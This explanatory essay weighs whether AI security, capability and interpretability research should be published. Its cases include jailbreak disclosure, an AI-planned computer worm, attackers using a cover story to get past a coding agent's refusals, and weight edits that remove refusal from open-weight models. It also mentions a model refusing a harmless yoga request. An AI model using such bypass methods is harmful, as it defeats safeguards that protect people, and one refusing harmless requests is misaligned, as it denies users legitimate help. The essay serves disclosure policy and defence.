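| Where the weakness is | Does a repair exist? | Does it spread fast? | Does it end the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hosted model | Usually a partial one, such as a filter or further training | Yes, because every customer uses the developer's copy | Often only for the reported version of the attack |
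| One open-weight model | The developer can release a better version | No, because old copies keep working | Not for anyone who keeps the old copy |
| All current models | Often none | No, because many companies have to act separately | No |

Repairs reach users of a hosted model faster than users of ordinary software, because the developer changes its own copy and every customer has the new version at once. Organisations have to install most repairs to ordinary software themselves, and many don't. In 2025 they fully repaired only 26 per cent of the critical flaws on the US government's list of flaws attackers are known to use, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026).

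Preventing jailbreaks altogether is much harder than blocking known examples. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found an automatic way to produce jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots, and they warned the companies before publishing. The companies blocked the examples in the paper, but the researchers could still generate new ones.

The risk of publishing an attack on an open-weight model depends on whose copy is attacked. Someone who jailbreaks a copy on his own computer has no reason to install a safer version, but he can often retrain the model to stop refusing, so a published jailbreak gives him little that he lacked. But a company might use the same model to run an assistant that reads customers' emails, and an outsider might try to manipulate that assistant into harming the company. The company would want a fix, but the developer may have no way to contact the company,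 because people can often download weights without identifying themselves.

When a weakness is common to all current models, there may be no fix to wait for. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* describes an experiment in which researchers posted articles about a concept they had made up, and 8 of 10 AI search services cited the articles within seven days. The researchers reported their findings to all ten services, and six replied that they would take them into account in future products. The researchers also suggested defences, such as drawing on a wider range of websites, but had not tested any of them. In such a case, researchers can't use the routine to decide when to publish, and waiting helps only if someone uses the time to look for a fix.

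Shayne Longpre and colleagues tried to adapt the routine to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They proposed that researchers report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers of general-purpose AI would accept reports about harmful behaviour as well as security holes and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company whose system might have the same flaw.

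The promise of protection would help researchers because developers' terms of use often forbid the testing that finds jailbreaks. OpenAI's reward scheme for security flaws excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023. The coordination centre would help most with shared weaknesses, since a researcher who warns only one company leaves the others exposed. But the centre could only speed up warnings, not fix the weaknesses, and criminals would want to steal its growing collection of working attacks.

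### Do attackers use published methods?

The harm from publishing an attack depends on whether malicious people use it. For years there was little sign that they did. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared academic attacks on AI systems with what criminals were doing. Many academic attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if its input changed slightly.

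The researchers studied a commercial system that detects phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have designed to fool the system. Nearly all the evidence in those 100 pages suggested low-effort visual tricks, some of which phishers had used for decades. The researchers conceded they couldn't be certain without asking the attackers.

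Another limitation is that the sample contained only pages the system could not classify confidently, so it would have missed any attack that got a page confidently classified as harmless. But other evidence supported the same conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures for this kind of attack and found only a handful of matches. They also studied a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team had planned to use a standard academic technique but dropped it because it needed too many tries, and won through detailed knowledge of how web pages work.

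Cost probably explains most of this. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks that defenders won't recognise, not computing such an attack. If he is right, publishing a method saves an attacker little, but publishing a well-engineered tool could save a lot. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences and found that 51 per cent had released their code, though research code is rarely a tool of this kind.

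In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, citing earlier work by Apruzzese and offering no new evidence. It also argued that a real attacker can't see inside the model. That is true of a company's private detector, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its gradients.

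Most of the recent evidence concerns attackers who use AI as a tool. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed attacks by users of Anthropic's models, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The telecommunications company Verizon used some of the results in its yearly report on data breaches. A typical attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some with as many as 50, according to CGTN (2026). Yet fewer than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, TechTarget reported. Verizon concluded that AI was mostly automating attacks that defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this might soon no longer be true. Anthropic emphasised the more worrying result that attackers were using AI in the later and more complex stages of their operations.

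These figures leave out attackers whom Anthropic didn't catch and those who ran open-weight models on their own machines. But incident investigators saw much the same thing. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Mandiant had found malware that queried AI models while running, but it did not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and technical failures. In the spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, its coding agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but even there the attackers got past the model's refusals with a cover story rather than an algorithm from a paper.

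Attackers do use finished tools. Early in 2026, a suspected Russian-speaking attacker scanned the internet for vulnerable FortiGate devices, which companies use to protect their networks. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security firm Team Cymru had traced CyberStrikeAI, an openly released AI tool for testing security, to an internet address used in that campaign. Team Cymru saw 21 addresses running the tool between 20 January and 26 February, according to SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*, though some may have belonged to legitimate testers. This is only one case, but it fits the Sophos explanation because the tool's engineering was already done.

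Attackers are also getting faster at using newly published software flaws. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5. The list includes only flaws that attackers have used, so these figures measure how quickly attackers act, not how often publication leads to an attack.

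Kutscher reports Mandiant's estimate that the mean time to exploit a flaw was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the repair was released. When attackers already know of a flaw, keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone, and a long delay leaves users exposed without their knowledge. But if attackers don't yet know of it, publishing before a repair is in place gives defenders only a few days to respond, far less than a hospital needs.

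### Recognising a risk and acting on it

An AI agent built to break into computers is much closer to a finished tool, because anyone who has it can point it at a new target. Of the 54 papers on such agents surveyed in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, 21 released their code and another 6 printed the prompts that direct the attack. Only 4 said they had withheld code or restricted access to it for security reasons, and 23 didn't mention whether it was available.

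Researchers took much more care over the safety of their own experiments than over misuse by others. Forty-nine of the papers described how the researchers kept the agent from doing damage during testing, for example by running it on an isolated network. But few papers took a concrete step against misuse. Of the 31 that discussed it, almost half offered no countermeasure, not even general advice on securing a network.

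The counts depend on what researchers wrote down, and researchers may have withheld the code for some of the 23 silent papers out of caution. If they did so for all 23, and if general advice counts as a countermeasure, the number of papers in which researchers acted on the risk rises from 8 to 38. This is the most generous estimate and is probably too high.

Acting to prevent misuse can have drawbacks for researchers that writing a paragraph about it does not. Releasing code wins citations and lets other people check the work, so researchers have reasons not to withhold it. Reporting a jailbreak takes time and may mean admitting to a breach of the developer's terms. In nine papers, researchers had deliberately bypassed the safeguards on a model, and none of the papers mentioned telling the model's developer. The survey suggests that researchers see these bypasses as a by-product of their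 work rather than a finding. Most of the agents also automated known attacks, so there was no new software flaw to trigger the usual disclosure process.

Six leading security conferences now reserve the right to reject papers that don't meet their ethical requirements. One of them, USENIX Security, asks researchers to list protective measures or the risks that remain without them. The survey argues that this probably won't be enough, because researchers can satisfy most of the rules by writing more. It recommends that conferences ask specifically how researchers will release their work and what defenders can do about it. It also recommends a common practice for reporting bypassed safeguards that gives developers time to respond before the methods become widely known.

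### Three decisions in 2026

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* distinguishes between documenting a weakness and making it easier to exploit, and it applies that distinction to its own results. In its tests on eight open-weight models, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from about 11 per cent to about 19 per cent. It reports an overall grade for each model, average results for each type of harm and each category of attack, and its scoring rules, but withholds the prompts, the code and the identity of the particular attacks.

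The team also withheld each model's results for each type of harm, partly because it couldn't yet give reliable margins of error. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish more than averages across models. But specialists in child sexual exploitation advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to such abuse, so the team hopes to publish those once they are accurate enough. The decision therefore depended on who could use the information as well as how severe the harm was.

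Because a published result can't be recalled, the team judged every release by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. This is stricter than Davis's test, which weighs harms by how probable they are. It may be stricter than necessary here, since all the jailbreaks came from existing research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. Attackers could find most of them anyway, so withholding the list mainly denies them a guide to what works. Withholding it does more to protect the benchmark, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but it also means outsiders need permission to check the results. So far a member organisation has reviewed the attacks, which is a weaker check than a review by someone unconnected with the project.

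*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, which uses an AI model to plan a different attack on each machine. The worm runs an open-weight model on computers it has taken over, so no AI company could cut it off and the researchers had no maker to warn. In 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of about 20. The test was fairly easy for the worm, since every machine had a known type of weakness and none had security software.

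The researchers briefed several Canadian government bodies and sought guidance from their university, where people had to design new procedures for such research. They published their results but withheld the worm's code, many of its tools and the structure that organises the model's reasoning. They had also decided not to add features that would help the worm hide. They plan to release the test network openly and are arranging for vetted researchers to apply for the rest. They thought the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks because people could not prepare for the threat without a scientific account of it.

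Guan and colleagues withheld the right parts. They say the software around the model made the attacks possible, since earlier evaluations had judged models of this size too weak for them. But attackers can also learn from the paper that a small model is enough. The horsepox paper had a similar effect, and withholding details can't prevent it. The paper also helped defenders by showing that the worm took about five days to reach half the network and left recognisable traces, though a real attacker could try to hide them. Guan and colleagues also want shared standards for which details to withhold, so that each team doesn't have to invent its own.

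Ordinary coordinated disclosure suits *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* much better, because the flaws were in conventional software. The paper replaces the names of the flaw types with numbers while disclosure is under way. Secrecy also protects the test, as it does for the jailbreak benchmark, because future models might otherwise learn the solutions in training. Other researchers can ask for controlled access.

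### The case for publishing

People are bad at judging their own defences. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Security researchers still follow this principle, because a defence that relies on attackers not knowing how it works may fail without warning.

AI researchers have repeatedly found that defences were weaker than their designers' tests suggested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, and defeated six completely and one partly. The designers had tested their defences against the attacks they knew, but some of the defences disrupted those attacks without removing the weakness. In October 2025 a group that included Nasr and Carlini tried stronger attacks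 on twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had failure rates close to zero in their original reports.

Software repairs can fail in the same way. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, AI agents wrote repairs and the researchers then tested those repairs with further attacks. In 92 of 524 checks, some of them on unfinished repairs, the original attack no longer worked but another one did.

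Testers whom a company hires and binds to secrecy do find flaws, but they see only the systems they are hired to test and can't warn anyone else about what they find. Because the 2018 result was public, every later designer could learn that a whole approach to defence was unsound. If it had stayed private, other teams would probably have kept making the same mistake and telling their users that they were safe.

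Users need this information too. A hospital deciding whether to let an AI assistant read patients' messages can't weigh a risk it hasn't been told about, and the seller has little reason to disclose it. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that could get past all its biology safeguards, and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is reasonable for a prompt that might help someone make a weapon, but if companies handled all flaws this way, customers would have to rely on each company's account of its own failures. Users most need to know about a weakness when it has no fix, because their only protection may be to keep the system away from anything important.

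These are strong reasons to publish the existence of a weakness, its severity and the general method of attack, but much weaker reasons to publish a ready-made tool. The 2018 paper didn't have to include a program for attacking a particular company's product to be useful, and the hospital needs to know how often an assistant fails, not how to make it fail. The benefits are also limited, because after more than a decade of published attacks, researchers are much better at showing that a defence fails than at building one that lasts.

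### Which of Davis's premises hold

Attack methods clearly fit Davis's premise that knowledge can serve good and harmful ends, because the only way to test a defence is to attack it. They fit less well with his premise that people are bad at forecasting the balance between the two, because a jailbreak's harmful use is obvious. But people can know how someone could misuse a method without knowing how much harm will result. The early fear that criminals would adopt sophisticated academic attacks has mostly proved wrong so far, which supports Davis's premise.

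Davis's rule about evidence favours publishing methods, since critics haven't shown that academic attacks on AI systems do more harm than good. Critics have a better case against releasing complete agents for breaking into computers. Attackers have used at least one such tool, and when an agent only automates known attacks, its release teaches defenders little that they couldn't learn from a description and test results. Shevlane and Dafoe's worry that publication may help attackers more than defenders is most convincing for these agents.

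The premise that society can control harmful uses holds fairly well for hosted models, whose developers can block a reported attack and ban people who try it. It fails for a program like the worm, which would run on hijacked computers with a model that nobody can withdraw.

Davis's claim that nobody can suppress a discovery permanently is most convincing for simple jailbreaks, because people with no training find them by talking to a chatbot. Keeping one secret is nearly hopeless, so researchers lose little by publishing it once developers have had a chance to respond. The worm, however, took a skilled team and a lot of engineering to build. Someone else will probably build one eventually, but withholding parts of the work may delay that long enough to help, if the owners of vulnerable networks use the time to secure them.

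## Should results that show dangerous capabilities be published?

Readers who learn that an AI model can break into a company's network, or guide a beginner through virology, may learn only that it is possible, not how to do it. Publishing that fact alone is often safer than publishing an attack method, but a report of a dangerous capability usually contains more.

### What readers can learn from a result

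Suppose a company finds that its model can break into a test network. The company could disclose that the model can do this, how well, how the testers got it to do so, and what the model produced. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, which testers do with carefully worded prompts, software tools, extra training and repeated attempts.

The philosopher Bostrom (2011) named several ways true information can do harm in *Information Hazards*. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop without further help, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to create the hazard. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to potent information, even if it is already public.

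| What the company discloses | Example | Main hazard | What readers lose if the company withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model can break into a company network | Idea: others learn that an attempt can succeed | Any warning at all |
| Strength | It succeeds seven times in ten, at $50 a try | Attention: attackers learn that this route is cheap and reliable | A way to judge how urgent the danger is |
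| Elicitation | The prompts, tools and training the testers used | Idea or data, depending on the detail | A way to tell a weak model from a weak test |
| Output | The working attack | Data: others can use it as it stands | Direct proof |

Attention can be worth a lot to an attacker because, as Bostrom points out, there are countless ways to do harm and it takes effort to find the best one. Suppose an attacker has $n$ equally promising approaches, only one of them works, and each costs $c$ to try. On average the attacker will spend

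$$\frac{n+1}{2}\,c$$

before succeeding. With 99 approaches at $100,000 each, that comes to $5 million. If a published result narrows the list to 9, the cost falls to $500,000, even though the publication contained no method. Defenders looking for the same weakness save just as much, so the effect on security depends on who acts on the news.

Withholding results can also cause harm. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable, which is roughly what happened when Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing. Bostrom deliberately left aside how common or serious the hazards on his list are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Showing that a result poses one of them therefore isn't enough to justify withholding it. People still have to weigh the harm against the benefit, as Davis wanted.

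### What companies report about biology

Developers of leading models publish system cards, documents that describe a new model and the safety tests it went through. The tests for biological and chemical weapons are mostly questions about laboratory work. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically give scores, summaries or selected examples, but not enough for an independent researcher to rerun the test. Some developers show outside reviewers more than they show the public. In its April 2026 safety policy, Anthropic committed to publishing risk reports with as few redactions as possible and giving external reviewers private versions.

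*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reporting these tests, after consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Developers should, for example, explain which threat a test concerns, what score would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, how human experts did on the same questions, and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. They should also print a sample question, with the dangerous parts blacked out if necessary. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body such as AISI, which then confirms in the system card what it has seen. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly designed test could meet it as long as readers could see the test's flaws.

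In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write STREAM, then compared it with the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed of the time. Of the 23 criteria listed in the paper's results, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, and no card met the other seven. None of the cards included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of what evidence would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

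Many of the omissions had little to do with danger. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the rest, although on one test the experts had faced a harder version. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. The new model did better on a harder version that the test's designers recommended soon afterwards, scoring 44 per cent to o1's 35.

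Knowing how experts scored on a test gives a would-be poisoner almost no help, but without that score readers may not realise that a model has done better than the experts. Companies could therefore say much more about how strong a capability is without adding to the risk. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write the documents reporting these results on aggressive commercial schedules. Those schedules probably explain more of the gaps in the documents than fear of misuse does.

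Elicitation is harder to deal with. The same model may fail with a simple prompt and succeed with tools and many attempts, so a low score is reassuring only if readers know how hard the testers tried. But a complete account of their methods could also show people how to get dangerous help from the model. Companies and governments have a common interest in telling each other that a system is dangerous, even when they compete, though sharing the methods that make it more dangerous is much riskier. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out ways of getting past a model's safeguards if they share them with at least one outside body. A reasonable compromise is to publish the amount and type of effort (hours, attempts, tools, and whether the model could still refuse) and withhold the prompts that worked.

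### A trial with 153 novices

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on that difference. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. The researchers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody practised the whole process.

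Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is not statistically significant, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

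The results also showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. Of the people with AI, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without it, and people with AI generally got further through the procedures. In an analysis not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

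Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to complete the core tasks. Both estimates were far too high, which supports Davis's view that even experts are bad at predicting what a piece of knowledge will let people do. Their error is also a good reason to publish such trials. Policymakers had relied mostly on question sets and theoretical projections, and this result gave them a measurement without teaching anyone how to do the tasks. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and approved publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies.

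Attackers could learn a little from the paper, such as that the models often got DNA sequences wrong and that participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But these findings are about models from mid-2025, so they lose their value quickly, and so does the reassurance the trial offers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models were improving and people were getting better at using them. Anyone who cites the trial in late 2026 as proof that AI doesn't help novices is relying on evidence about models several generations old.

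### HAWK, where Anthropic published the attack

In cryptography, researchers can sometimes publish everything, including the output. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. Quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, and HAWK was a scheme designed to withstand them. By 2026 it had reached the third round of a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, and had survived two years of expert review.

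Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK. HAWK's security comes from disguising a regular grid of points in very many dimensions. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker undo the disguise, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one. Anthropic had several copies of the model work together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work.

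The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and check, and cost about $100,000 in computing. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers had thought that breaking the smallest version would take about $2^{64}$ steps. It now takes about $2^{38}$, which is fewer by a factor of

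$$\frac{2^{64}}{2^{38}} = 2^{26} \approx 67 \text{ million}.$$

The larger versions remained impractical to break. The designers could have restored the lost security by doubling the key length, but that would have made HAWK too inefficient to compete.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. In July it posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list and released a full paper and demonstration code at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

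Anthropic was right to publish all of it. Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack put no one at risk, and NIST holds its competitions in public so that people can find such flaws in time. The code also let anyone check the claim within hours. At the same time, Anthropic announced an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This result was much harder to check because the attack, though 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, is still far too slow to run on any computer. Two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

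Keeping the HAWK attack secret would have gained very little time. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. If that researcher had already heard about the attack, knowing that one existed may have helped, which is the mechanism behind Bostrom's idea hazard. No harm came of it here, but the same head start could matter if the discovery were a weapon.

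The work on AES also shows why readers need to know about elicitation. At first the model reported that there was nothing to find because the cipher was too well studied. The researcher replied that models tend to give up on problems they think are impossible, and over the next few days kept urging it to look for something worth publishing. If the researcher had stopped after the first runs, Anthropic could have reported in good faith that the model couldn't do this kind of work. Anthropic printed the researcher's messages, including the typing errors. They contain no cryptography, so attackers gain little from them, but other testers can learn not to trust a model's first negative answer.

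The riskier part of the announcement was Anthropic's general remark that many ciphers in modern systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain weaknesses that AI models will soon be able to find. This is a useful warning to the people who maintain those systems, but attackers can also use it to decide where to look. Anthropic asked what researchers should do when a model breaks a cipher that people depend on, but left the question for governments, universities and industry to help answer.

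### Flaws in systems people depend on

Suppose a model found a much faster way to break RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature, but only for 1024-bit keys. These keys are obsolete, and US government agencies had to stop signing with them after 2013, but some old equipment still uses them.

HAWK's designers could end the danger by withdrawing one proposal, but the owners of old equipment would have to replace their keys one by one, and some wouldn't know they had a problem. A public warning that short keys had become weaker would give them nearly all the information they could use, because the remedy is a longer key, which has been standard advice for years. They wouldn't need the details, and a working program for breaking the keys would mostly help attackers.

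Anthropic faced a real and much larger version of this problem in April 2026, when it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws. It disclosed that the capability existed and how strong it was, but withheld the most dangerous output, the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

A fixed deadline for disclosure would have been hard to apply to so many flaws at once. Suppose a model finds 3,000 flaws and the software's maintainers can check and repair 50 a week. By the end of a 90-day deadline they will have repaired about 650, and publishing on schedule would expose the other 2,350. Even before this, some maintainers had trouble keeping up with reports, and Anthropic acknowledged in July that people were struggling to sort, verify and repair flaws as fast as models found them.

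Anthropic protected users from the particular flaws by withholding the details, but criminals and rival companies could still learn from the announcement that AI can find flaws on this scale. They would probably have learned this soon anyway, since open-weight models were only months behind in hacking skill. The announcement gave defenders those months to prepare.

### Warnings that outsiders cannot check

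Davis wanted scientists to speak up as soon as they saw a harmful application, and a company that kept quiet about a model like this would fail in that duty. But he also trusted scientists because other people check their findings, and nobody can fully check a claim whose evidence is secret. The company also has an interest in making the claim, because calling a model too dangerous for general release advertises how good it is and may help the company argue for rules that burden its competitors.

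Companies can also gain by understating a danger, because a finding of low risk allows a release to go ahead. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients ran a higher risk of heart disease.

How much proof people should ask for depends on what they would do in response. Let $p$ be the probability that a warning is true, $L$ the loss that a precaution would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of the precaution. Taking the precaution makes sense if

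$$pL > C.$$

Installing security updates sooner might cost a hospital $20,000 and prevent a $2 million loss if the warning is true. The hospital should then act even if it thinks the warning has only slightly more than a 1 per cent chance of being true. A law against releasing powerful open-weight models would cost society far more, so legislators should want independent confirmation first. A warning can therefore be worth publishing before it is proven. Unproven reassurance is more dangerous, because people who believe it may drop precautions they need.

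Vishwarupe and colleagues note that AISI and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London both published their own assessments of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had redacted key sections of its risk report and relied heavily on its own test methods, so other researchers could not reproduce its main results. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider these the most cooperative conditions that now exist. Claims about software flaws become easier to check with time, since researchers can publish the details once the software's makers have fixed the flaws, but they may never be able to publish the details behind claims that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

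Vishwarupe and colleagues call the general problem an "evidential inversion", meaning that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. They want NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to require every paper that makes such claims to list them and show the evidence for each. Researchers would normally publish everything needed to rerun a test. If that would create a serious risk, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If confidential review were also impossible, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to conclude that a model is safe enough to release. The conference would begin with a checklist, try confidential review on at most five papers in the second year, and add public labels and penalties in the third.

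The last rule is the best part of the proposal, because a company could still keep its secrets but would have to claim less. But companies mostly justify their releases in system cards and on their own websites, where NeurIPS has no authority. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. That is true of much of their research, but less obviously true of the documents that accompany a product. They also admit that few people are qualified to sit on the panel and that some of them have ties to the companies. They would exclude anyone who had worked with the researchers under review in the past five years, which would shrink the pool further. Techniques for proving a claim without releasing its evidence might eventually reduce the panel's work.

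The proposal also applies the same standard to warnings and reassurances. A researcher who found that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, but could not show anyone the evidence, would be unable to present the finding as established. That standard is reasonable for claims that a model is safe but probably too strict for warnings, since people can often take easy precautions long before anyone has proved them necessary.

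## Should interpretability tools and alignment findings be published?

Interpretability resembles the basic science that Davis defended. Researchers look for the mechanism behind something an existing model does, often without knowing what use the answer will be. In 2022, for example, researchers at Anthropic described a mechanism called the induction head. When a word appears a second time in a text, the induction head finds what followed it the first time and makes the model more likely to repeat that. This helps explain how a model can pick up a pattern from a few examples.

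Interpretability also needs outside checking more than attack research does. Anyone can see whether a jailbreak works, but an explanation of a mechanism can be convincing and wrong. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to combine permutations, ways of reordering a set of objects, and explained how the networks did it. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and came to a different explanation. Both papers passed peer review. If a company called a model safe because of an unpublished explanation, outsiders could not check that explanation for mistakes.

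People who want to keep some of this research private fear two harms. Findings about safeguards could help someone remove them, and findings about how models work could help developers build more powerful models before anyone can make them safe.

### Removing refusals from open-weight models

The best-known example of the first harm came from research into why chat models refuse dangerous requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight models, the largest with 72 billion weights. In each one they found a single pattern in the model's internal activity that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

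Arditi and colleagues also showed that a small, permanent change to the weights had the same effect as suppressing the feature and did little damage to the model's other abilities. They released their code. They thought the result showed how defenceless open-weight models were, and hoped it would inform the debate about releasing them responsibly.

Publication allowed later researchers to correct this account by showing that the mechanism was less simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own internal pattern, but adjusting any of these patterns had much the same effect on behaviour.

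Many people were already removing models' safeguards by retraining them before 2024. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that the number of new models of this kind on Hugging Face rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The growth began more than a year before the refusal paper, which mainly gave people a cheaper method.

A later count suggests that low cost alone wasn't enough to bring the refusal finding into wide use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 repackaged copies. Until November 2025, people produced about 89 altered models a month, not counting copies. Then someone released a tool that automated the work, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. By early 2026, people were using the tool to make more than half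 of the new models. The refusal finding had been in print for 17 months when the tool came out, but using it had still required some knowledge of how models work inside.

10a Labs relied on a single AI classifier to sort the models and didn't measure its error rate. The monthly averages also can't show whether the 2024 paper raised output somewhat before the tool appeared. But the jump after the tool's release is large, and it fits the evidence on attack methods that criminals mostly ignored academic papers and adopted finished tools.

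Many people want an altered model for role-play or because ordinary models refuse too much, so such a model isn't necessarily used for attacks. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used altered models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. New applications became much more common from mid-2025, before the tool came out, as the models became easier to install. So the later large increase in altered models hasn't yet clearly led to more misuse, though nobody has measured how much harm people have done with them.

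On this evidence, publishing the refusal finding was reasonable. It warned developers of open-weight models that refusal training is a weak safeguard, and they have at least one better option. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes evidence that leaving harmful topics out of the training data protects open-weight models more robustly, although it calls the available protections immature overall. If a model never learned how to make a weapon, removing its refusals won't reveal the instructions. The finding is also little help in attacking a hosted model, because outsiders can't access its internal activity. Releasing the automated tool is much harder to defend, because it taught researchers little about refusal and people could use it without understanding how refusal works.

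### Does interpretability speed up AI progress?

In 2023, alignment researchers debated online whether the second harm was serious enough to justify keeping interpretability findings private. The findings might improve models directly, inspire someone else's improvement, or help developers find and fix a model's faults sooner. At the time, there was little evidence that they had improved models directly.

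The disagreement was mostly about relative speed. Suppose that publishing a finding brings dangerous models forward by $c$ months and brings the means of making them safe forward by $s$ months. The time people have to spare then changes by

$$s - c.$$

Pessimists expected $c$ to be larger because making AI powerful is easier than making it safe, and more people work on it. Optimists replied that interpretability was a tiny field, so each published result helped it much more than it helped the rest of AI. One participant would have accepted powerful AI arriving six months earlier if every developer got good tools for looking inside models, since such tools improve only when many people use them.

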